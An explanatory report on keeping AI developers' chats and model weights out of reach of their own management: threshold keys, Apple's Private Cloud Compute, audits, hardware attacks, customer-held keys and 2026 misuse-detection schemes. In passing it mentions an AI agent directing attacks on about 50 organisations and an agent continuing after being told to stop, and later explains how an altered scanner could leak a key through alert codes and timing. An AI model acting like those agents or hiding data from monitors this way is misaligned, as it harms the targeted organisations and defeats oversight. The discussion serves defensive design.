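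Ceremonies suit the root key because ICANN needs it only a few times a year, to sign lists that anyone can read. A safety team might need to open many chats a day, and the keyholders would have to judge each request by its stated reason and could not publish the chat. Benaloh and colleagues think election trustees probably would not notice if an organiser asked for extra decryptions. Holders of a chat key could do better by requiring the user's report or the filter's alert, limiting the number of chats opened per day and publishing the totals.

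Decrypting also gives up more control than signing does. A module signs a list and keeps the key, so the next signature needs another ceremony. Once the holders decrypt a model's weights or a chat, whoever runs the server can copy the data and no longer needs the holders to get access. ICANN's reliance on detecting misuse doesn't carry over either, because ICANN can replace a root key but nobody can take back a leaked conversation.

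A developer could instead have outside holders sign changes to its systems. Its servers would load new software or a new access rule only if three of the five holders had signed it, which would stop management from secretly changing the rules. But whoever controls an ordinary server can turn off this check, so the developer would need sealed hardware like the kind Apple has built for running models.

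### Sharing control of the model itself

In principle, several parties can run a model together without any of them having all its weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists "shared model governance" among the unsolved problems of model security, and describes many of the tools it surveys as hypothetical and speculative.

The method with the least overhead is to give different layers of the model to different companies. Every prompt has to pass through all of them, so any company can stop the model by refusing to take part. The calculations don't change, and the overhead is mainly the delay in sending data between companies. But each company can read its own layers, and one that had most of the model might be able to train replacements for the rest.

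Secure multi-party computation hides the individual weights too. Suppose a weight is 11, and one party holds 4 and the other 7. To multiply the weight by 3, each party multiplies its own number by 3, and the results, 12 and 21, add up to 33. If they split each weight at random and take remainders, as in Shamir's scheme, neither party learns anything about the weight.

Other steps in a model are harder because the parties have to exchange messages. As an illustration, if a model has 80 layers, each layer needs 50 exchanges, and each exchange takes 20 milliseconds, the messages alone take 80 seconds for every token (roughly a word). Putting the parties' computers in one building would speed up the exchanges, but would also make it easier for one intruder or one court order to reach them all. In 2023, a research system called PUMA took about five minutes per token when three parties used it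 to run a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by today's standards. An ordinary graphics chip can produce dozens of tokens a second from a model of that size.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. The threshold example above has this property in a limited form. Someone who doesn't know that the message is 5 can double the encrypted 15, which becomes 7, and the holders will decrypt the result as 10, twice the message. (They divide 7 by 3 and get 10, because 3 × 10 = 30 also becomes 7.) A neural network needs addition as well as multiplication, and the schemes that allow both require far more computation for each operation than ordinary arithmetic does.

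With such a scheme, a developer could run a model whose weights it couldn't read, and outside keyholders would decrypt only the answers. But the keyholders would have to approve every answer, so in practice their software would approve them automatically, with little human judgement. A customer could also encrypt her own prompts so that only she could read the replies. The developer would then be unable to read her chats or scan them for the attacks that Anthropic gives as its reason for storing conversations.

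These methods usually begin with a finished model, so the other parties have to trust that the developer deleted its original copy of the weights. Training the model under shared control from the start would avoid this, but training takes far more computation than answering a prompt, and shared control would add the same overhead to every step.

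## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: building servers the operator cannot read

In 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to handle. Apple promises that nobody but the user can read these requests, not even its own administrators, even while a server is processing them. Anthropic uses reviewers and an access log to control which staff get access, whereas Apple tried to build servers that give staff no way to read the requests.

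Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's account of the design, says that researchers can't verify an ordinary cloud provider's promise not to log prompts, and that an engineer who logs in to fix an outage can copy whatever the server is handling. Because the model needs readable text, Apple designed the system to decrypt requests only on servers that run software the company has published.

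### One request

1. The phone asks for a server through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use token proves that the request is valid without identifying the user.
2. Apple's load balancer, the computer that shares out the work, suggests a small group of servers. The phone gets a signed statement of which software each one is running.
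3. The phone compares these statements with a public log of Apple's software releases and rejects any server that doesn't match.
4. It encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can read it.
5. One of them decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The signed statement is a remote attestation, and the rest of the design depends on it. The server's hardware computes F, a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, using a hash function like those behind tamper-evident logs. The server also has a public key, K, and only that server has the private key that goes with it. In simplified form, the chip then produces

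signature = Sign(chip's secret key, F and K)

The chip signs F, which identifies the software, together with K, the key the phone should use to encrypt its request. The phone can verify the signature because the chip's maker has certified the chip. If F and K weren't signed together, the operator could send the phone the F of a server running the correct software with a K of the operator's own, and then decrypt the request.

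### What Apple left out

Apple's servers have no remote login and no debugging tools. They run only code that Apple has signed beforehand, and nobody can add more while a server is running. They have no general-purpose logging, so engineers receive only measurements and error reports that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance. If a server writes user data to its disk by mistake, the data becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the disk's encryption keys change.

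Apple also tries to prevent anyone from steering a particular person's requests to a particular server. Requests reach the load balancer without information identifying the user, and the phone encrypts each request so that only a few servers can decrypt it. If an attacker controls one server out of 1,000 and each request is encrypted for ten chosen at random, the attacker can decrypt about 1% of requests, and won't know who sent them unless the text identifies them. The attacker would need to control about 67 servers to have an even chance of reading one chosen request.

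Apple could still write a new version of the software that saved every request. But phones would not send requests to servers running that version unless Apple entered it in the public log, and Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. Apple also publishes the software, provides tools for running it on a Mac, and pays researchers who find serious flaws. So Apple, like Anthropic, can change its rules, but doing so would leave evidence.

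Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a software version after logging it, so a bad version could handle requests for three months before outsiders could examine it. Apple also writes the software on the phone, and could in principle release an update that skipped the check, which researchers would also have to catch.

### Meta's and Google's versions

Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp, Private Processing, in April 2025. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) gives summaries of unread messages as the system's first use. In May 2026 Meta used the same technology for Incognito Chat, a way to talk to its AI assistant in which "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations", according to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026). Google introduced Private AI Compute, which serves its Pixel phones, in November 2025.

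Apple designed its own servers for this purpose. Meta uses a trusted execution environment built into commercial chips, a walled-off area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read, even with administrator permissions. Google combines this approach, known as confidential computing, with its own AI chips.

| | Apple (2024 design) | Meta | Google (2025 release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the chips | Apple | AMD and NVIDIA | Google and AMD |
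| Who checks the server's software | The user's phone | The user's phone | Google's central system |
| Who keeps the public log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
| Who hides the user's address | An outside relay | Fastly's relay | An outside relay |
| What researchers can inspect | All software images and some source code | Software images and some source code | Fingerprints of the software |

The second row matters most because a Google phone trusts a key held by Google's systems, which check the servers on the user's behalf. Google's staff and managers therefore run both the servers and the systems that check them.

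### What outside reviewers found

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before its launch and gave both access to the source code. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, report on 12 engineer-weeks of work by the firm Trail of Bits. They found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards. They also confirmed that the WhatsApp app refuses to connect to a server that shows evidence of tampering.

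But they found 28 problems, eight of them severe, and some would have let Meta's staff defeat the attestation. The servers loaded certain settings after the chip had computed F. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an insider could have used those settings to load code that copied every message, and F would still have matched. The attestations also carried no date or random number, so someone who broke into a server once could have kept using its old attestation and keys indefinitely. Meta now has the chip sign a fresh random number from the phone as well.

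Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly fixed four, including two of the severe ones. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor.

The other firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the same service. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings. For example, Meta supplied phones with one of the keys for the anonymous route and could have used this to single out users. Phones now get that key from Fastly. The reviewers concluded that users still have to trust Meta to guard its signing keys, not to hide anything in its unpublished code, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

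The reviews are good evidence that Meta built what it described, and that outsiders with enough access can find serious mistakes. But the reviews covered message summaries in early 2025, not Incognito Chat. The public also can't repeat them, because without the full source code it can't rebuild Meta's software and compare it with what the servers run.

NCC Group also spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system, but did not cover the AMD-based platform or the phone apps. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found that someone who studied the timing of traffic through the relay might be able to identify users. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google considers the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

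Anderson and colleagues expect the system to protect users well against a rogue administrator. But they write that user data is safe from outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. Google could have its central system approve a modified server that sent out copies of everything. Google calls the audit a foundational step and has promised ways for outsiders to verify more themselves.

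Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the design "exceptional" within days of Apple's announcement. It gave an opinion of Apple's plans and did not test the servers.

### What users still have to trust

The phone accepts an attestation because the chip's maker has vouched for the chip. The maker could misuse its signing keys to vouch for a fake chip, and so could anyone else who obtained them. Anderson and colleagues add that whoever designs and builds the hardware can always hide a way of getting data out. Apple and Google both make chips for their own systems, so they have this power over their own users. Meta would need help from AMD or NVIDIA, or a stolen key.

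Apple has since divided some of this power. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, in 2026 it began running its most demanding requests in Google's data centres, on Intel and NVIDIA chips. Google owns the machines, but Apple's devices send requests only to servers running software that Apple has approved. For parts that could leak user data, Apple requires attestations that rest on at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor is not enough to forge them. Apple also lists all the hardware in a ledger that allows only additions. It planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

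Publishing code helps only if somebody reads it carefully. The flaw in Meta's settings was subtle, and the people who found it had the source code and Meta's cooperation. Outsiders with only the finished program would have had more trouble finding it.

### When the operator owns the machine

Physical security is the weakest point, because these systems are supposed to restrain the company that has the servers in its own building.

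In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, weeks after two similar ones. The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD chips, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. They could then bypass NVIDIA's protections too. The attack was cheap and took about three minutes, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

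An operator with a chip's attestation key could sign the approved F with its own K. The phone's checks would pass and the public log would show nothing unusual, but the operator could read the request on an ordinary computer. This is worse than a bad software release, which at least leaves an entry in the log.

Intel replied that the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope (Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025)). AMD's protections don't cover advanced physical attacks either, as Hess and colleagues had already warned. Excluding these attacks is defensible for a chip maker whose customers rent servers from a cloud company that physically secures them. It doesn't help a WhatsApp user who is worried about Meta, because Meta controls physical access to the servers.

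Hess and colleagues assumed in their review that insiders might have physical access, but didn't attempt any physical attacks. They advised Meta to accept only chips whose history it could document, and to put servers in housings that would show tampering. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log, so an attacker who breaks a chip elsewhere can no longer pass it off as one of Meta's. Meta could still attack a listed chip.

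Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks improbable because they require physical access, special tools, expert or inside knowledge, and time, all of which Meta has. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) acknowledges that its NVIDIA chips don't encrypt their own memory, or the links between chips when a model needs several. To protect those links, Meta relies partly on their speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them.

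Even so, reading chats this way would be much harder for management than editing an access list. Management would have to send people with tools into a data centre, and any of them might reveal it. The relay would still hide which user had sent a request, so management would get a sample of anonymous chats instead of the specific chat it wanted.

Apple's protections against hardware tampering go further than Meta's published measures. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, fits a switch that detects opening, and has an observer from outside the company monitor the checks before the server enters service. The observer's visit comes before the server handles any requests, so an outsider who could return unannounced to inspect the seals would restrain the operator more.

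### Hardware that holds the weights

The same technology can protect a model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles for such a system, though it doesn't describe one that Anthropic had built. The developer encrypts its stored weights, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a server whose attestation shows that it is running approved software. The developer could then run its model in another company's data centre without giving that company the weights.

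Anyone who can edit the key service's rules can give themselves access to the key and then decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could do this with a stolen administrator's account, but a developer's management could make the same edit legitimately. The strictest option they describe is to generate the key inside the sealed environment and never let it out.

The paper also suggests that, for dangerous models, even the developer may need to lose direct access to its own weights. The developer could train the model inside a sealed environment, or train it normally and then destroy every readable copy. Outsiders would have to trust that every such copy had been destroyed, as with copies of Clipper's keys. The paper leaves the design of sealed training to others.

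Some security researchers want purpose-built hardware instead. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all the model's calculations inside. It would accept prompts and return answers, but have no command for releasing the weights. ICANN's modules protect the root key in much the same way, but they only have to hold a short key and produce signatures, while a weight module would need the computing power of a full AI chip.

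The main benefit is simplicity. Today's trusted execution environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. A module with no operating system would have far fewer places to attack, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure. The module could also help countries verify one another's promises about how they use a model.

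The module would not stop someone from training an imitation of the model on its answers. Gekker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and suggest limiting how much each answer reveals, which could also make the answers less useful. Engineers would also have to find a way to update the module without opening a new route to the weights, and decide who controls its keys. If the developer controls them, the module protects the weights from everyone except the developer.

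As of July 2026, nobody had such a module ready for use. Firms estimated that it would take 18 months to four years to make one that could resist tampering by a major state, and Gekker and colleagues thought the complete device was probably several years from production.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes entire data centres designed around protecting a model, with links that carry data in only one direction. Developers could build these sooner, and RAND thinks existing technology is good enough. But the software would be fixed and outside connections limited, so RAND recommends the centres mainly for national security, emergency services and trials. They are meant to keep out foreign spies, and would restrict the developer's own access only if someone else ran them and the developer had no other copy of the model.

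### Why developers hold back

AI developers are interested in sealed hardware when it keeps other people out. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to run models on such hardware. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both developers will offer private clouds by mid-2027, and points out that a company can't hand over chats it can't read.

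Sealing the weights against the developer would be much more disruptive. A module that only answers prompts would stop researchers from examining a model's internal calculations to learn why it deceives people, and from retraining it, which requires changing the weights. Some of this work makes models safer, so a developer has a legitimate reason to refuse to seal the weights, in addition to commercial ones.

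Engineers also need enough information to fix faults. According to Gekker and colleagues, the barriers to sealed systems include a lack of suitable monitoring tools and uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without looking inside. Meta lets its servers export filtered error logs for this reason, but each kind of log it allows is another way data could leak. Developers also want to catch people who misuse their models, and eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when its operator can't see the conversations.

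As a compromise, a developer could seal the copies of a model that serve customers and keep one research copy in its own offices under a two-person rule. This would leave thieves far fewer places to steal the weights from, but management would still have the research copy.

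## Customer-held data and keys: the OpenAI and Anthropic schemes of 2026

A developer can leave stored conversations with the customer, or encrypt them with a key that the customer can withdraw, instead of sealing its own servers. OpenAI previewed a scheme of this kind on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced one on 1 September. Both companies want to use software to search business customers' conversations for signs of misuse without letting their own staff read them.

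### Why businesses wanted nothing stored

Under zero data retention, the provider stores neither prompts nor answers, so there is no archive for a thief to steal or an employee to browse. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it only to eligible businesses, mainly those that use their APIs. OpenAI's version doesn't cover ChatGPT's free or paid consumer plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

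Many of these businesses hold other people's confidential information, and some must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Customers also told Anthropic that adding another company that stores their data takes a lot of work, because they must notify all their own customers and update contracts.

Under zero retention, a provider can screen for misuse only one request at a time. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they look like preparation for a break-in. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against about 50 organisations,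 in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

The companies also want to catch agents that misbehave without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that carries on after its user told it to stop. A request normally includes the conversation so far, so checking single requests can already catch some of this misbehavior, but it misses patterns that span separate conversations, accounts or agents.

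The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that software can't detect such patterns unless it retains some information. Both companies have therefore kept the name "zero data retention" but changed what it involves. The provider still keeps no conversations, but the customer now has to store them, which means protecting an archive she may not have had before.

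### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic's June rule required data from anyone using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days. The security research firm Securosis complained that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had introduced the change on its Bedrock service without warning, and that a single command applied it to a customer's whole account. Securosis also asked whether Anthropic could be trusted to resist US government pressure to hand over the data.

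Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models because of a US export-control directive, InfoQ (2026) reports. Data sharing stayed on for customers who had enabled it to use the models, and InfoQ advised them to restore their previous setting.

Anthropic had warned in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that its rule posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and announced its own scheme, Private Safety Processing, as a way to keep offering zero retention. Thirteen days later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributes the change to business customers' concerns.

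OpenAI's preview may have hastened Anthropic's announcement but can't have been its only cause. Anthropic says it developed the scheme with more than 100 customers. Eight members of a financial security group, whose roster includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi, had spent months on it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Customers of that size can refuse to buy a model until the terms change. Neither scheme covers individual consumers, who lack that leverage if they object to having their chats stored.

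As The Stack explains, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can now store it in their own cloud accounts. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change.

### The two schemes

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | The customer's own infrastructure or, in a planned option, OpenAI's storage | The customer's own cloud account |
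| Who controls the key | The customer | The customer, if she chooses this option |
| Who runs the scanning software | OpenAI | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google for the versions of Claude they operate |
| What the customer receives | Full alerts | "Safety Cases" without prompts or responses |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Status in early December 2026 | Previewed in August, in tests with early customers | In public beta |

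Anthropic's scheme entered public beta in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It works with Claude on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's Foundry service is still to come. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can load into its own monitoring system. The team can then look up the conversations and determine what happened.

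According to Anthropic, customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer who wants all three must switch on each one. The customer also pays their cloud provider for the storage.

OpenAI planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but there was no public sign of either by early December. Anthropic has documented how to set up the keys, but outsiders can't use that documentation to check the scanning software.

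### How a customer-managed key works

The customer creates the key in a key service run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. She gives the provider permission to use it there, which she can later withdraw. The provider doesn't encrypt the records with this key directly. Pulumi's *Customer Managed Keys*, the documentation for another company's cloud product, describes the usual arrangement of two layers, in which the customer's key encrypts a data key and the data key encrypts the records. In outline:

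1. The provider's software creates a data key and encrypts the records with it.
2. The customer's key service encrypts the data key with the customer's key.
3. The provider stores the encrypted records and the encrypted data key, and erases the readable data key.
4. To read the records, the provider's software asks the key service to decrypt the data key. The service checks that the customer still allows this and logs the request.
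5. If she has withdrawn permission, the service refuses and the records stay unreadable.

The XOR operation that split Clipper's keys (0 where two bits match, 1 where they differ) can serve as a toy cipher.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Record | 0110 |
| Data key | 1011 |
| Encrypted record | 1101 |
| Customer's key | 0101 |
| Encrypted data key | 1110 |

The provider stores only 1101 and 1110. To read the record, it sends 1110 to the key service, which combines it with 0101 and returns 1011. Combining that with 1101 gives back 0110. If the service refuses, the provider can't tell which of the 16 possible data keys is the right one. (Real systems use stronger ciphers and much longer keys.)

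Withdrawing the key doesn't erase copies already made. If the provider's software has kept the key, 1011, in memory, it can still open the record, and anyone who has saved the decrypted record, 0110, doesn't need the key. Anthropic's systems briefly cache keys, so a withdrawal may take a short time to take effect.

The two layers make it easy to change keys. When a Pulumi customer adds their first key, the system re-encrypts only the short data keys. But because the data is unchanged, a stolen data key still opens the old records.

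Permanently revoking a key can hurt the customer more than the provider, so few customers would do it on mere suspicion. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* lists chats, projects and files among the things a customer's key can protect. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK* warns that Anthropic can't recover them if the customer deletes or disables the key, and that she can't switch back to ordinary encryption because enabling the feature is permanent. OpenAI tells customers that a permanently revoked key makes their data "irretrievable by design" and that they will have to start a new workspace.

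Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can more realistically threaten to cut off Anthropic's access to the monitoring data, because the data is in her own account. She can stop Anthropic's software from using her key and still open the data herself, though Anthropic could then refuse to serve her its newest models.

A customer should also check what her key covers. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says the company will encrypt "certain" stored data with it. Google Cloud doesn't use customers' keys for the prompt logs it keeps to monitor abuse, and authorised Google employees may assess flagged prompts. A customer's key may therefore not protect the logs that worry her most.

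### The scanning software needs readable text

The scanning software has to decrypt conversations before it can search them, so it has permission to use the customer's key. The key keeps out a thief or an employee without that permission. OpenAI argues that its staff can't read the content because they have no copy of the key, but this is true only if they also can't alter or observe the software that uses it. An engineer who could update the scanner could make it save everything it decrypted.

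Anthropic answers that only automated systems have access and that the customer keeps her own audit log. The log would help against an employee who opened the storage separately. It wouldn't help much against an altered scanner, because the scanner is supposed to read the conversations. If it opens 10,000 conversations on an ordinary day, the log will contain the same 10,000 entries on a day when it also copies them.

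The scanning may happen outside the customer's account. Anthropic warns that her cloud provider may charge for "data egress" (data leaving its storage), which suggests that in some set-ups the conversations travel to Anthropic's servers. Where Amazon or Google operates Claude, that company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic's management would then need that company's help to read the archive. The customer has to trust Amazon or Google instead, but she may already store her other files there.

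Remote attestation, which iPhones use to check Apple's servers, could also show which scanner was running. The customer's key service could then release a data key only to a scanner version that the customer or an auditor had approved. Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that attestation and similar tools can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. But neither company's announcement of its scheme mentions attestation.

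Attestation also requires an outsider to examine the approved software, and *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises Google's Private AI Compute for making this difficult. Attackers keep changing their methods, so a provider will want to update its scanner often. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved challenges. A customer who had to approve every update would either delay her own protection or approve updates without reading them.

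Even a trustworthy scanner would leave the same gap as key escrow, because the provider's servers could still save a copy of each prompt when the model reads it. Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy once a conversation is in the customer's storage, but the customer can't check this from their own account.

The schemes therefore protect old conversations better than new ones. If Anthropic's management decided next month to read a customer's chats from this month, it would have no archive of its own and would need the customer's key. But the customer's storage and key would not stop Anthropic from copying new prompts as they arrived.

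### What an alert can reveal

The provider also decides what the scanner looks for. Anthropic's examples include attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Neither company published its full detection rules in its announcement. This is sensible because attackers would study the rules, but it means customers can't tell whether a rule has another purpose.

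For example, management could add a rule that flags any conversation about buying a particular rival and labels it "fraud, medium severity". The alert would not include the prompt, but anyone who saw it and knew about the rule would learn of the customer's plan.

OpenAI says it will see only an alert's category and severity, which limits how much each alert can reveal. If there were 20 categories and five levels of severity, there would be 100 possible alerts, and each could carry at most

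log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits

An altered scanner could still leak a 256-bit secret key in 39 alerts, or fewer if it also encoded data in their timing. A single free-text summary could contain the whole key. A fixed format with a daily limit on alerts would therefore make large leaks much harder.

Customers would need a way to enforce the alert format. They could route every alert through their own system before it reaches the provider and reject any with an extra field. OpenAI already plans to send customers full alerts, so they might notice 39 strange ones, but they would also have to know that the provider received nothing else.

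Anthropic sends its Safety Cases to the customer. It says its enforcement systems still apply to all traffic under the temporary arrangement that preceded the beta, so it presumably receives some signal when it needs to suspend an account. In its announcement of the permanent scheme, Anthropic doesn't specify what that signal contains.

To link an attack across several customers' accounts, the software would also have to keep a record from each, perhaps a risk score or a list of internet addresses. Neither announcement says whether the provider stores such records or for how long. If the records were detailed enough, keeping them would amount to retaining customer data.

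### Exceptions

OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero retention, so that staff can review and report them. US law requires it to report apparent cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that this exception appears in a footnote to the announcement. On Bedrock, AWS may also store and review flagged material.

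The exception shows that a zero-retention system can pick out particular content, save it and show it to a person. It could flag a doctor's innocent medical photograph by mistake. Few customers would object to the stated purpose, but they rely on the company's word that it uses this ability for nothing else.

Anthropic's temporary return to zero retention for the Fable models has wider gaps. It generally covers only customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic may withdraw it, "including in response to misuse". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives an end date of 31 December 2026 for customers using Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on Bedrock. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic with those models for up to 30 days, and its staff may review traffic that software flags. AWS says it won't share the stored conversations with Anthropic. Customers who want to avoid this storage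 need the permanent scheme working for them by the end date.

### When the customer is the attacker

Anthropic's reviewers could open a flagged conversation under the June rule, but under the new schemes the customer's own staff investigate. This works well when a thief has stolen an honest company's credentials, because the company wants to find the thief and knows who should be using its account. Its staff may also be better able than Anthropic's to tell whether a strange request was part of someone's job.

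It works badly if the customer is the attacker. The alert then warns the attacker, who can change tactics, delete the evidence or invent an innocent explanation.

The provider can still suspend an account based on an alert, but it will make more mistakes if nobody can read the conversation. Suppose 10 of its 10,000 business accounts are malicious, and the scanner flags nine of them along with 1% of the honest ones. About 100 of the 109 flagged accounts would then be honest. Reviewers who could read the conversations could clear many of these customers. Without that review, the provider has to suspend all 109 accounts, leave the nine attackers active, or ask every flagged customer to explain.

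OpenAI lets customers share conversations to appeal or help an investigation. An honest customer usually has a reason to agree, but a law firm or a bank may not be allowed to, so a refusal is only weak evidence of guilt.

A dishonest customer could also share an edited conversation. To detect this, the provider could combine each conversation with a long random number, keep a fingerprint of the result, and store the number only with the customer. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the text, but the provider could later use it to check whether the customer had shared the original. The provider couldn't recover a conversation the customer had deleted, although it would know one was missing.

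The risk depends largely on who gets these terms. A large regulated bank is unlikely to run a hacking operation, and it has a security team to read the alerts. Anthropic also allows temporary zero retention for eligible business customers of certain products built on Claude, and is working to broaden this. As more companies join, it becomes more likely that one of them is malicious or has nobody reading the alerts. Gogia says that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it, and a small firm may have nobody to investigate.

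## Outside custodians: Microsoft's German data trustee and TikTok's American data

A large bank can guard its own archive of chats, but a small firm or an ordinary user would need someone else to do it. Microsoft and TikTok have each put users' data under another company's control because people feared what a government might make the owner do with it.

### Microsoft's German trustee

In November 2015 Microsoft announced a separate cloud for German customers, many of whom worried that American authorities could order the company to hand over their files. It appointed T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, as "data trustee". The files stayed in two German data centres, and T-Systems controlled physical and remote access to them under a contract governed by German law.

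Customers could open their own files normally, but a Microsoft engineer needed permission from T-Systems or the customer to repair a system that held those files. T-Systems then opened only the part that needed repair, watched the engineer work, and closed it afterwards. At Anthropic, a colleague of the person asking approves access to model weights and does not have to stay and watch.

Microsoft stopped selling the service to new customers in 2018 and closed it in October 2021. It said that customers' needs had changed and that the German cloud's isolation made it hard to give them the features other customers had. Microsoft Teams, for example, never became available there. The service also cost up to 25% more than the ordinary one, and German newspapers reported weak demand.

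No public report suggests that T-Systems gave anyone improper access. The arrangement seems to have failed commercially, because too few customers would pay extra for an older version of the product. An AI developer would probably face the same problem, since its customers expect new models every few months.

In 2025 Microsoft announced Data Guardian, a cheaper alternative to the trustee arrangement for European customers. Staff who live in Europe approve and monitor remote access by engineers outside Europe, and a tamper-evident log records it. The procedure resembles the German one, except that a Microsoft employee, rather than the trustee, can refuse access.

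### TikTok and Oracle

The Chinese company ByteDance owned the video app TikTok, and US officials feared that China's government could demand data about the app's American users or influence what they watched. In 2022 TikTok proposed a plan called Project Texas, named after the home state of the software company Oracle. It had four main parts.

1. A new American subsidiary would employ everyone with access to US users' protected data, under directors whom the US government had approved.
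2. Oracle would store the data and control the gateways through which any of it could leave for the rest of ByteDance.
3. Oracle would inspect the app's source code and compile it (turn it into a program that phones and servers can run), so that ByteDance couldn't substitute a different version after the inspection.
4. The government could have the app shut down if TikTok broke the agreement.

The government never signed the agreement. TikTok carried out much of the plan anyway and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it. Without the government's signature, though, Oracle's powers depended on a contract with the company it was supposed to restrain.

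BuzzFeed News reported in June 2022, based on recordings of more than 80 internal meetings, that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. In one recording, a TikTok manager said Oracle was supplying little more than bare machines and TikTok was running its own software on them. That December, ByteDance admitted that employees had looked up journalists' data, including their IP addresses, to find out who was leaking to them, and it fired four people.

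These incidents took place before the new system was complete, so they are evidence that TikTok needed a custodian, but not that custody had failed. Later events are more damaging to the plan itself. According to a January 2024 Wall Street Journal report, managers sometimes told the subsidiary's staff to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside the official channels, even though the subsidiary was by then running. The rules also had gaps. In 2023 TikTok told senators that its definition of protected data excluded some information about creators it did business with, and that it kept some of this information in China.

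### How an update can reopen access

A custodian can keep the client's staff away from the data, but it has to let the client's software read it, or the service won't work. Suppose that software sends an error report out of the custodian's building every hour. The client could write an update that hides a few users' messages in the reports, and the custodian would see an approved program sending the usual report.

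To prevent this, the custodian has to understand each update before installing it. In the court case over TikTok's future, the US government said that the platform had 2 billion lines of source code and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. Oracle would have had to review about 1.8 million lines a day while ByteDance kept changing the code. The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance's engineers updated the recommendation algorithm so often that the subsidiary's staff struggled to check every change.

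Oracle could save time by reading only the lines that had changed, but a small change can have large effects in a system the reviewer didn't write. Reading the code is also not enough if the program loads new settings later, which is how Meta's staff could have got around attestation on its WhatsApp servers. Nobody can find out what a trained model will do by reading it line by line.

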